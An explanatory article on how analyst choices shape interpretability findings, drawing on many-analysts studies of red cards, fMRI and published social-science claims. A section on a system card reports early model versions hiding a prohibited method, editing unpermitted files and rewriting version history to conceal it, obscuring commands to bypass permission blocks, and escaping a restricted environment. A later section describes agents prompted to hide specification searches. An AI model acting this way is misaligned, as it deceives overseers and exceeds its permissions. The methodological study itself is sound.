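# Analyst choices and disagreement over what interpretability methods find inside AI models

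## What analysts choose when they read a model's internals

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Mechanistic interpretability does this by examining the numbers inside the network, and AI developers now use its results as safety evidence. For example, a researcher looks inside a language model for signs of misalignment, meaning that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and reports whether an internal pattern connected with deception was active. That report depends on many choices by analysts, including which layer of the network to study, which tool to train on it, how large to make the tool, what to name the patterns it finds, and how strong a signal must be to count.

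Competent people can defend more than one answer to many of these questions. The open choices are called analyst degrees of freedom, and one complete set of choices, from raw data to conclusion, is called a specification. A finding probably reflects something about the model if it holds under most reasonable specifications, but it may mostly reflect the analyst's choices if it appears under only a few.

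### Activations and the tools for reading them

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer reads from a list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its output to that list. The stream at layer 20 is therefore the sum of the input's representation and the outputs of all layers up to that point. An analyst can record the stream at any layer, or the output of a single component before it is added to the stream.

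The activation of a single neuron is hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find such directions. Its encoder takes an activation list h and turns it into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero entry by a direction from a learned set, the dictionary, and adds up the results to give a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large body of text:

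‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, so it penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. A larger λ gives fewer active directions per token and a worse reconstruction. Each learned direction, together with its activation, is called a feature (some papers say "latent"). The formula favours directions that rebuild the activations accurately with few active at once. Researchers hope these directions will also be meaningful, but the formula has no term for deception or any other human concept.

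This standard recipe still leaves analysts many choices. Researchers usually set the dictionary size as a multiple of the length of h, and Barez and colleagues list reported multiples from 2 to 16, depending on the layer. A popular variant drops λ and keeps only the k largest entries of z, with reported values of k commonly between 32 and 150. Another variant learns a separate threshold for each feature. According to the survey, no variant is best in all settings, so the choice among them is a degree of freedom in the strict sense.

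Training produces features as numbered directions without names. To label a feature, a person or a language model collects the passages on which the feature is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, requiring that its activation both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Reading the top passages gives evidence only about prediction. To learn whether the direction has any effect in the model, the analyst has to raise or suppress it and watch the output.

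An analyst using a probe starts with a concept. She collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, then trains a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, to distinguish the two groups using only the model's activations. If the classifier works on new texts, the activations carry information about the property, but the model may not use that information. In the survey's example, a probe flags deceptive reasoning, and researchers still have to intervene on the model to find out whether the flag was a false alarm.

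An analyst who identifies a circuit claims that a subset of the model's components or features, and the connections between them, together produce some behaviour. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a whole dataset of queries. Others trace the features that led to the answer on a single query. The finding therefore depends on the dataset or query, and a circuit that recovers the model's performance on one set of prompts may not do so on another.

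### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

Psychologists worked out the consequences of this kind of freedom earlier, after a run of published results that many of them did not believe. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions made while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop, whom to exclude, which measures to combine and what to control for. They checked roughly 30 articles in one journal for how researchers handled reaction times that were too fast to be genuine. Some excluded the fastest 2.5% of responses, some excluded those more than two standard deviations from the mean, and others used fixed limits of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them.

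To measure how much such choices increase false positives, they simulated experiments in which no real effect existed, drawing 15,000 samples for each scenario. By convention, a test should give a false positive 5% of the time. The rate rose to 9.5% when a researcher could choose between two related outcome measures or their average. It was 7.7% when the researcher tested after 20 observations per group and, if the result was not significant, added 10 more per group and tested again. Choosing whether and how to control for gender gave a rate of 11.7%, and being free to drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. When all four were combined, the rate was 60.7%.

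They also ran a real experiment and reported that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger (p = .040). Every number in the report was true, but the short version left out a third song, the significance checks after about every ten participants, and a dozen or so other questions that participants were asked. The experimenters used the answer to one of those questions, the age of the participant's father, as a control. Without that control, the difference was far from significant (p = .33).

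Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that analysis choices can make a p-value misleading even when a researcher runs only one test. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices the researcher makes, such as exclusions, codings and which comparison to look at. If she fixes φ beforehand, the p-value has its usual meaning. If she runs many tests and reports the best result, she is fishing. Gelman and Loken think researchers usually run a single test but choose φ based on the data, which they write as T(y; φ(y)). With different data, she would have run a different and equally reasonable test. A p-value describes what would happen over repeated draws of the data, so it also depends on the tests she would have run.

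Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its wording concerns health care or the military. The predicted pattern might appear only among men, which could be explained by men being more ideological, or only among women, which could be explained by women being more sensitive to context. Suppose there is no effect, the study has equal numbers of men and women, and the researcher looks at both groups but tests only the one where the pattern seems stronger. Although she runs only one test and reports it honestly, she gets a significant result whenever either group would have produced one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%, about double the nominal 5% rate.

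The same thing happens in published work. Gelman and Loken discuss a paper relating men's arm circumference and social class to their views on redistribution. In the American sample, the key result was not significant on the original attitude scale. It became significant after the researchers noticed that two of the items were unreliable in that sample and removed them. Gelman and Loken allow that this decision may have made perfect sense, but it still depended on the data.

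They add that forking paths do little harm when real differences are large, samples are big and measurement is precise. An analyst of a language model can usually have as many tokens as she likes, so sampling noise is less of a worry than it was in studies of 20 undergraduates. Measurement is still a concern, because more tokens do not by themselves show whether a direction means what its label says, and analysts often choose the label after looking at the data.

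Looking back on their article, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) had become advocates of preregistration, in which researchers write down their measures and analyses before collecting data. They recommended that researchers working with existing data show that a result holds across many equally valid specifications. Preregistration stops φ from depending on the data, but there can still be more than one sensible choice of φ. Two teams can each follow a sensible preregistered plan exactly and reach opposite answers. Studies in other sciences have measured how often this happens by giving one dataset to many teams.

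### Concealment features in a system card

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used findings about the model's internals as evidence about misalignment. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic released this one in April 2026, after deciding to offer the model only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

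Cover-ups by early versions of the model occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, according to kenhuangus, who writes a newsletter on AI agents and describes three of them. In one, the model got the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then tried to disguise how accurate its answer was. In another, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to change and altered the version-control history to hide the edits. In the third, it tried to get past a permission block by obscuring what a command did. The newsletter quotes the card's finding that "features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation, and avoiding suspicion" were active alongside the relevant reasoning.

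According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of that part of the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, using a snapshot of the model from post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes a model's behaviour as an assistant). The analysts then picked out the features that mattered causally by using gradient attributions, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would change the output. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A companion page, *Section 4b*, describes a second use, in which an automated pipeline sampled transcripts from post-training and monitored features for deception, reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) and awareness of being under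 evaluation.

Anthropic judged the model to be the best aligned it had trained by essentially every measure available, and the risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. The internal findings contributed to a more worrying claim, that in these rare episodes the model was in some sense representing its own conduct as concealment. In June 2026 Anthropic made a stronger claim about a successor, Mythos 5, writing that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out.

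The autoencoder adds little evidence of the cover-ups themselves, because the transcript already shows that the model rewrote a file history. It adds a claim about what was going on inside the model at the time, and that claim rests on the feature labels. Several of the labels would have fitted the story. If the "guilt" feature had been active and the "avoiding suspicion" feature silent, an analyst could still have written sensibly about a model that recognised its own wrongdoing. If the analysts decided which features counted only after seeing which were active, this is another case of φ(y), without anyone fishing for a result. The attribution step helps by tying a feature to the output, but it does not test whether the feature's label is correct. The labels matter more in monitoring, where a feature may be the only reason anyone opens the transcript.

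The finding also appears in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which mentions the concealment features in the same passage as the model's escape from a restricted environment. The passage presents a learned direction and its label as one more fact about the model, alongside an event that people could observe directly.

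### A constructed dispute: team A and team B

In this invented example, two teams study an agent that writes and runs code. Both receive the same model and the same 1,000 transcripts of its work. In a few dozen transcripts, the agent changes a file and leaves the change out of its summary to the user. Team A reports that a "concealment" feature is active in these transcripts, while Team B reports that it found no such feature. Neither team has made a mistake in its code, and each can defend every step it took.

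They could have parted ways at any of these points, roughly in the order in which an analyst reaches them:

1. What counts as concealment. Leaving a change out of a summary might qualify, or the team might require some sign that the agent was steering the user away from it.
2. Which activations to record: the layer, the residual stream or a single component's output, and every token or only those around the edit.
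3. Which tool to use. A team that trains a probe for concealment is asking something different from a team that trains an autoencoder and looks through what it has learned.
4. What text to train the tool on. General web text contains few coding agents, and the agent's own transcripts contain little else.
5. The tool's design and size, which for an autoencoder means the variant, the sparsity setting and the dictionary size.
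6. The seed, the number that fixes the random starting point of training. Most analysts would hardly call this a choice, but somebody has to set it.
7. How to search for candidate features: by reading labels, by comparing transcripts with and without the omission, or by attribution to the output.
8. How to label the candidates, including who or what writes the label, how many passages they see, and whether they see weak activations as well as strong ones.
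9. When to call a feature active. One token above zero in a long transcript may be enough, or the team may want a clear excess over ordinary transcripts.
10. What further test to demand before reporting, such as suppressing the feature to see whether the agent then mentions the change.

Each team has run one of the possible specifications. If each of the ten points had only two defensible options, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 specifications. The true number is hard to determine because most points have more than two options and some combinations make no sense.

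A reader also can't tell from the two reports how much the teams disagree. Both autoencoders may have learned nearly the same direction, which team A called "concealment" and team B called "edits to version-control files" because it read a different sample of passages. Team B's smaller dictionary may instead have no separate direction for concealment, only a broad one for file operations that is also active in honest transcripts. Or both teams may have a feature with the same name that is weakly active in the disputed transcripts, but team B set its threshold just above that level of activity. In all three cases, someone deciding whether to deploy the agent would learn only that one team found concealment and the other did not.

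## What happens when many teams analyse the same data

The dispute between team A and team B is a single case, so it can't show how common such disagreements are or how large they usually get. In a many-analysts study, the organisers give dozens of teams the same data and the same question, have them work separately, and compare their answers. Since the data are identical, any difference between the answers comes from what the analysts did.

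### How a many-analysts study works

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. They first settled on a single data set. A sports statistics company supplied records for the 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and for the 3,147 referees those players had met during their careers. Each of the 146,028 rows paired one player with one referee and listed how many matches they had shared and how many red cards the referee had shown the player. Two raters who did not know the research question scored skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale.

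The organisers left the rest to the teams. Each team had to pick a statistical model, decide which rows to exclude, and choose its covariates, the other variables an analyst adjusts for, such as a player's position or height. It also had to deal with rows that were not independent, because the same referee appears in many of them and some referees show more red cards than others.

Each team submitted a description of its method along with its result. The other teams commented on the method without seeing the result, and every team could then revise its analysis. Twenty-nine teams, with 61 analysts in total, submitted a final version.

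Teams that use different statistical models report results in different units, so the organisers have to convert them to a common one. Here they used the odds ratio, the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A value of 1 means no difference. The organisers can then compare the sizes of the estimates or the teams' conclusions, which in this study meant whether each team found a statistically significant effect.

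Two simple measures describe a spread of conclusions. The modal share is the share of teams that gave the most common conclusion. The flip rate is the probability that two teams drawn at random gave different conclusions. If N teams took part and nᵢ of them reached conclusion i, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The flip rate is zero when everyone agrees and about one half when a large group splits evenly between two conclusions. It is the more useful number for someone who has one report and wonders whether a second team would have contradicted it.

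### The same estimate with different conclusions

Of the 29 teams that analysed the football data, 20 found a significant positive effect, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant negative one. The most common result was shared by 69% of teams (the modal share), and two teams picked at random would disagree 44% of the time (the flip rate).

The estimates were closer together than those conclusions suggest. They ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, but 24 of the 29 fell between 1.02 and 1.48. The largest estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so the team that produced it was among the nine that found nothing significant. Two other teams both estimated 1.28. One used a logistic regression with three covariates, got an interval from 1.04 to 1.57, and counted as finding an effect. The other used a linear model with six covariates, got an interval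 from 0.77 to 2.13, and counted as finding none. These two teams disagreed only about how certain the estimate was, but a tally of significant results doesn't show that they agreed on its size.

The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates. Apart from the number of matches played, which every team included, only playing position appeared in more than half of the analyses. The choice to adjust for a player's league and club probably affected the conclusions. The leader of one team noticed that it might account for some of the non-significant results. This adjustment was debatable because the dataset recorded a player's league and club only at the time of collection, while his red cards came from his whole career. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these covariates to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide which version to keep.

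Silberzahn and colleagues checked whether statistical expertise, peer ratings of the analyses or prior opinions explained the spread in estimates. Of the nine teams with clearly more statistical expertise, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the rest, and the estimates were about as dispersed in both groups. The median odds ratio was 1.31 for analyses that other teams had rated highly and 1.28 for those rated lower. Team leaders' opinions before they saw the data were not significantly related to their final estimates, although with only 29 teams a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

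### Similar brain maps with different answers

Teams can also agree on nearly everything until the last step. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) asked 70 teams to analyse the same functional MRI scans, which record changes in brain activity during a task. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, a later paper that reused the results, describes the design. The scans came from 108 people making decisions under risk. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to a particular feature of the task. Teams could start with the raw scans or with a version the organisers had already processed. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community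 changes*, a review of reforms in research practice, no two teams prepared the data in the same way.

Each team submitted its unthresholded statistical maps along with its answers. These maps give a number for every small cube of the brain, measuring how strong the evidence of activity is there, before any cutoff is applied. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that the yes-or-no answers varied considerably even among teams whose maps were highly correlated.

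This can happen because a team still makes several choices after it has produced the map. It sets a threshold, corrects for having tested thousands of places at once, and decides where the named region begins and ends. If activity in the region is close to the threshold, a small difference in any of these choices can change the answer from yes to no. The dispute between team A and team B could have arisen in the same way. The brain-imaging organisers could recognise this only because they had collected the maps as well as the answers. Other researchers have since been able to use the maps too, and the later paper used those from 55 of the 70 teams in a meta-analysis, which pools many results into one.

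### How much the recorded choices explain

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried to trace differences in results back to individual analysis choices. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test the claim that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams used survey data from 31 countries, collected in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. The survey asked six questions about the role of government in areas such as pensions and health care. The organisers added figures on the size of each country's immigrant population and how it had changed. They promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever the result, to remove any incentive to find something striking. Teams submitted their analysis plans before running their models.

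Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from 1,253 models. A little over half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, and 16.9% were significantly positive.

The teams' conclusions were also split. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration, which brought the total to 89. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged it untestable with the data in 12. The modal share is 61% and the flip rate is 55%, but both depend on how finely one sorts the conclusions. "Reject" generally meant that the results were inconclusive or consistent with no effect. Combining those 54 conclusions with the 12 "untestable" ones lowers the flip rate to 39%.

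The organisers then examined every model and listed 166 decisions, among which they counted characteristics of the researchers, such as experience and prior beliefs. They used regressions to see how much of the variation in results could be explained by the 107 decisions that were each shared by at least three teams. Research design choices explained 2.6% of the total variance and researcher characteristics at most 1.2%, while 95.2% remained unexplained. The total includes differences between models from the same team. Teams ran 17.5 models on average, often because they used a separate one for each survey question. Of the variance between teams, 82.4% was unexplained.

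In principle, a complete record of the analysts' choices would explain nearly all of the variance, including the 95% left unexplained, because two models run on the same data can differ only if somebody specified them differently. The regressions estimated only each decision's average effect across all the models and the effects of a few pairs of decisions, and with 87 team-level cases the organisers could not add many more terms. A choice that raises the estimate with one set of covariates and lowers it with another will appear to have no effect on average. Breznau and colleagues also simulated 2,304 models by varying the choices, and 23 decisions explained only about 16% of the variance. Since only the choices varied in the simulation, most of their influence presumably came through combinations. Changing one choice at a time, a common robustness test, would miss much of that influence.

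Teams also interpreted their own results differently. The share of a team's tests that supported its stated conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Engzell (2023) objects in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that, with several measures of immigration and six policy questions, the teams were testing several hypotheses, not one. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that they meant to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

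### One hundred published claims

The organisers of each of these studies chose the question, possibly because they expected analysts to disagree about it. The results therefore show that wide disagreement is possible, but not how common it is. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, *Nature*, April 2026) took a sample of 100 studies to find out.

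The sample came from about 30,000 articles published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to economics and psychology. An earlier project had drawn a stratified random sample of 600 of these articles, and Aczel and colleagues selected from those until they had 100 that met their conditions. The data had to be obtainable, and the paper had to contain a claim that corresponded to exactly one statistical test. They also dropped a study if an attempt to reproduce the published number had failed, although nobody had made that attempt for nine of the 100. Clear mistakes in the original analyses should therefore be rarer in this sample than in the wider literature.

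The organisers took from each paper one claim that an effect exists in a particular direction. They made sure it described concepts rather than statistical procedures, and they removed rhetoric, changing "dramatically increased" to "increased". They then recruited 457 analysts, who completed 504 reanalyses, with at least five for every claim. The analysts worked alone and chose claims that suited their expertise.

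The analysts could also read the original paper, including its method. The organisers had considered hiding the method, but many papers mix theory and analysis so closely that removing it might also have removed something an analyst needed to understand the claim. Because they could see the method, some analysts may have followed the published approach when they would otherwise have done something else. Aczel and colleagues also mention that the opposite could have happened, with analysts avoiding the published approach because scientists like to have something new to report.

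Each analyst did two tasks. In the first, she tested the claim however she thought best. She could run as many analyses as she liked but had to draw a single conclusion, which the organisers put in one of three categories: same as the original, no effect or inconclusive, or an effect in the opposite direction. In the second, she produced one statistical result to compare with the published one. Where the original paper had reported several relevant tests, the organisers' instructions singled out one. The organisers might tell analysts not to exclude any data, for example, but they never prescribed the full statistical model.

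The organisers converted results from the second task to Cohen's d wherever they could. For two groups, d is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The organisers decided in advance to treat two results as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other.

| What the organisers counted | Out of | Share |
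|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 of the original | 396 reanalyses | 34% |
| Effect size within 0.20 of the original | 396 reanalyses | 57% |
| Every effect size for a claim within 0.05 | 95 claims | 5% |
| Every effect size for a claim within 0.20 | 95 claims | 23% |
| Same conclusion as the original | 504 reanalyses | 74% |
| No effect or an inconclusive result | 504 reanalyses | 24% |
| Opposite effect | 504 reanalyses | 2% |
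| Every analyst reached the original conclusion | 100 claims | 34% |
| More than half of analysts did | 100 claims | 80% |

By coincidence, 34% is both the share of effect sizes that fell inside the narrow tolerance and the share of claims on which every analyst agreed with the original authors.

### Why the percentages differ so much

Analysts matched the published conclusion about twice as often as they matched the published effect size, mostly because a conclusion is much easier to match. An effect size has to fall within a band only 0.10 wide, while a conclusion has to fall into one of three categories, one of which covers convincing effects of any size in the right direction. The median published effect in this sample was 0.43. An analyst who gets 0.30 for such an effect is well outside the band, but if her result is significant, she will still reach the published conclusion that the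 effect is real.

The 0.05 band is also narrow compared with the uncertainty in the original studies. In an experiment with 100 people in each group, random sampling alone gives d a standard error of about 0.14, so many of the results outside the band are not different in any way that matters. The wider tolerance of 0.20 is more informative, because a shift larger than that is substantial when the typical effect is about 0.4. Even with this tolerance, 43% of the reanalyses fall outside.

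Opposite conclusions were rare because the estimates mostly shrank instead of reversing. The average effect fell from 0.73 in the original papers to 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the median fell from 0.43 to 0.35. A modest drop takes a result out of the band, and a larger one makes it inconclusive, as happened to most of the dissenting analysts. Reporting the opposite effect requires an estimate convincingly on the other side of zero, which happened in 11 of the 504 reanalyses. The organisers suggest that the estimates may have shrunk because the original authors leaned towards larger effects, the reanalysts leaned towards smaller ones, or both.

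The figures for whole claims are lower because a single dissenter breaks unanimity. If every analyst had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original on every claim, all five would agree about 22% of the time (0.736⁵). The actual share was 34%, so the disagreement was concentrated in some claims. For 20 of the 100 claims, no more than half of the analysts supported the published conclusion.

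Agreement among five analysts is also limited evidence of wider agreement. If one competent analyst in ten would reject a claim, five randomly chosen analysts would still all accept it 59% of the time. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that five analyses may not capture the full range of defensible results for a claim.

### Which claims held up

All analysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the claims from experiments, but for less than a third of the claims from observational data. The organisers suggest this is because experimenters control more of the situation and record fewer variables, which leaves analysts with fewer choices. The comparison was exploratory, and many experimental results still varied between analysts.

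Self-rated expertise made no visible difference, but most analysts rated themselves highly, so there were few beginners for comparison. Volunteers also rated the quality of some of the analyses. Conclusions held up slightly more often in analyses rated medium quality than in those rated high, a difference the organisers say could be noise.

Larger samples did not help either, as the reanalyses inside and outside the tolerance had almost the same distribution of sample sizes. This is consistent with Gelman and Loken's point that forking paths do less harm in large samples, because they were concerned with patterns that arise by chance. A larger sample reduces the random error in each specification's estimate, but if two specifications measure slightly different things, their estimates converge on different values.

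Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce the bias towards larger published effects but do little about the spread in analysts' results. In the University of Groningen's *Large-scale study finds conclusions often diverge* (2026), Don van Ravenzwaaij argues that if analysts of a single study already differ this much, we should expect variation between studies and interpret failed replications with more nuance.

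### Language models as the analysts

Recruiting and coordinating dozens of human teams can take years. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) instead used language-model agents, which write code, run it and revise it after checking the output. They gave each agent a dataset, a hypothesis and an estimand, the exact quantity to estimate. Human teams sometimes disagree because they estimate different quantities, and fixing the estimand should prevent this. Each agent chose everything else, including how to clean the data and which covariates and model to use, then reported an estimate and whether the hypothesis was supported.

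They used three datasets. The first was the football data from Silberzahn and colleagues. The second came from a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take to do their work. The third was a long-running American election survey, used to ask whether ideology and policy positions are more closely linked in people who watch more television news.

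Four models from 2025 served as analysts, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from the Qwen family. Each model worked under five sets of instructions, or personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. The other two told the agent to search through many specifications for the strongest support it could find, and the more extreme of these also told it not to mention the search in its report. A separate agent then read the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs to check for invented results, wrong estimands and invalid methods, and 3,303 runs (67%) passed.

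Estimates from the runs that passed still varied widely. For the election survey, they ranged from negative to positive, so the agents disagreed about the direction of the effect as well as its size. The agents differed in how many covariates and what type of regression they used, how they calculated standard errors, and whether they pooled data from different election years.

The instructions given to the agents had a large effect on their conclusions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most extreme searching persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the election survey and 66 for the programming trial. Telling an agent to search had a larger effect than telling it to expect the hypothesis to be true or false, which made only a modest difference. Human analysts' prior beliefs similarly had little relation to their results. The choice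 of model also mattered in the football and programming data, but less in the election survey.

The audit rejected 53% and 57% of the runs under the two searching personas, compared with 21% to 23% under the others. The gap between personas narrowed but did not close. Some of the analyses that passed therefore came from a deliberate search for support. A reader who saw only one of these analyses could not reliably tell how it was produced, which is why Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

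In a further test, the researchers gave the agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the human team's original figure. At least for that analysis, the choices the team had not documented made little difference to the estimate.

It is doubtful that such agents count as independent analysts. No agent saw another's work, but the runs came from four models by two developers, and Bertran and colleagues warn that models may share blind spots inherited from their training data. In pilot runs, some agents recalled the published football result instead of analysing the data. The auditor's independence is also in doubt, because it was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models used as analysts. It passed 82% of Sonnet's runs and between 52% and 74% of the runs by the other models.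 Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have favoured analyses similar to those it would have done itself.

A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones for estimating what competent analysts in general would conclude. With an invented but modest correlation of 0.1, the 3,303 runs are worth about ten independent analysts, and adding thousands more would hardly change that. Human teams share textbooks and habits too, and the analysts of the 100 published claims had all read the original papers, so this is a difference of degree.

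The agents are better suited to showing what causes disagreement than to estimating how much human experts would disagree. A researcher can change one line of the agents' instructions, keep everything else fixed and rerun the analysis hundreds of times, which nobody can do with human teams. But the agents' results could vary less than human experts' results because the models share conventions, or more because the auditor passes analyses that a specialist would reject.

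## How to tell structural disagreement from error and vague questions

When two teams disagree about the same data, one may have made a mistake, they may have answered different questions, or the data may support both answers. The spread of results looks much the same in each case. Only part of that spread would remain if all the analysts were competent and made no mistakes, and measuring that part requires separating the causes.

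### Four sources of disagreement

A mistake is a step the analyst did not intend, and more care removes the disagreement it causes. In the invented dispute over the coding agent, team A might have loaded activations from layer 21 after deciding to study layer 20. Someone who reruns the code can catch this, and team A will withdraw its result once it knows.

Two teams can give different answers to a vague question and both be right, because they interpret it differently. "Did the agent conceal the change?" could mean "Did the summary leave out the change?" or "Was the agent steering the user away from it?" Neither team would withdraw its answer, so they need a question that names the estimand.

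Teams that ask the same precise question can still make different defensible choices. Team A might set a low threshold for calling a feature active to avoid missing anything, while team B sets a high one to limit false alarms. Poldrack points out in *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis* that a problem rarely has one uniquely appropriate workflow, because methods rest on different assumptions and make different tradeoffs. For example, an analyst may accept a little bias in an estimate to greatly reduce its variance. If the whole field adopted one threshold, the two reports would agree, but that would not make the threshold correct, and the finding would still depend on it just as much.

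The evidence may also fit several incompatible explanations equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. Suppose that in every transcript where the feature is active, the agent both hid a change and edited a version-control file. The labels "concealment" and "edits to version-control files" then fit equally well, and rereading those transcripts more carefully won't help the teams choose between them. They need new evidence, such as transcripts in which the agent edits such a file openly. Researchers who look for circuits in neural networks face the same problem.

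Structural disagreement is the disagreement that remains after analysts correct their mistakes and make the question precise, so it comes from defensible choices and from evidence that supports more than one answer. Analysts who share a convention may not notice that they made a choice or that the evidence supports other answers.

### The vague question in the red-card study

Critics of many-analysts studies say the organisers often mistake a vague question for deep uncertainty. Auspurg and Brüderl made this argument about the football study in 2021. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) reports an experiment designed partly to test it.

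In the analyst teams' reports on the football data, Auspurg and Brüderl found at least four versions of the question about skin tone and red cards. Some teams wanted to measure the overall difference in red cards between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Most wanted to know whether referees discriminate, which means comparing players who are alike in everything else that could lead to a red card. Others looked for the best predictors of red cards and checked whether skin tone was among them. Still others deliberately used unorthodox methods to widen the range of findings.

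The plain difference and discrimination are separate quantities. If X is skin tone and Y is red cards, the plain difference is β in

Y = α + βX + ε

and discrimination is β* in

Y = α* + β*X + γW + δZ + ε*

W stands for characteristics that happen to correlate with skin tone, such as age, since more dark-skinned players have entered European leagues in recent years. Z stands for routes from skin tone to red cards that involve no bias, such as playing position. β and β* generally differ if these controls are correlated with skin tone and also affect red cards, so two teams could each estimate their own quantity perfectly and still report different numbers.

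Most of the 29 teams had never stated a question, so Auspurg and Brüderl could not sort them by question. Instead they fixed the question as discrimination and ran a multiverse analysis, in which one team runs every specification in a declared set and reports all the results. For each of age, height and weight, they left the variable out, entered it as a straight line or entered it as a curve. They coded playing position in 12 categories, in five, or not at all. They adjusted for club, for country or for neither, and they included or omitted the player's share of victories. These options combine to give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 models.

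All 486 odds ratios were above 1, and their median was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31. Their standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the original teams. Two extreme estimates of about 2.9 account for much of that 0.45, so the comparison makes the critics' case look somewhat stronger than it is. The ten teams that Auspurg and Brüderl were certain had studied discrimination provide better evidence, because they were real analysts working separately and the standard deviation of their estimates was only 0.10.

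The critics also complained that some recruits were still bachelor's students, that the teams faced no strict peer review, and that working in a crowd may have tempted some of them to stand out. Inexperience was probably not the main cause of the spread, since the more expert teams' estimates varied about as much as the rest. Auspurg and Brüderl concede that much published social science asks equally vague questions, and that their 486 models leave out coding errors and flaws in data preparation. When a reviewer objected that the choice of models reflected their own judgement, they pointed to a separate reanalysis by Young and Stewart, who allowed many more functional forms and got a very similar distribution.

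Organisers of later studies gave analysts more specific questions, but the analysts still disagreed a good deal. Aczel and colleagues assigned one specific claim from each paper, and 43% of the new effect sizes still fell more than 0.20 from the original. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand for their AI agents and still got a wide range of estimates. Vague questions seem to explain much of the spread in the football study, but they can't be the general explanation for disagreement.

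Auspurg and Brüderl also warn that consistent results can be wrong, using their own result as an example. One of their models gave an odds ratio of 1.29 (p = .019). They calculated that a variable missing from the data could make this result non-significant if it had a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and a partial correlation of about 0.05 with red cards. The number of minutes each player spent on the pitch is one candidate, and they thought it fairly likely that the effect would disappear with better data. Because biased referees and an unrecorded difference between players both fit the existing records, another team analyzing the same data could not determine which explanation is correct, though data on minutes played might help.

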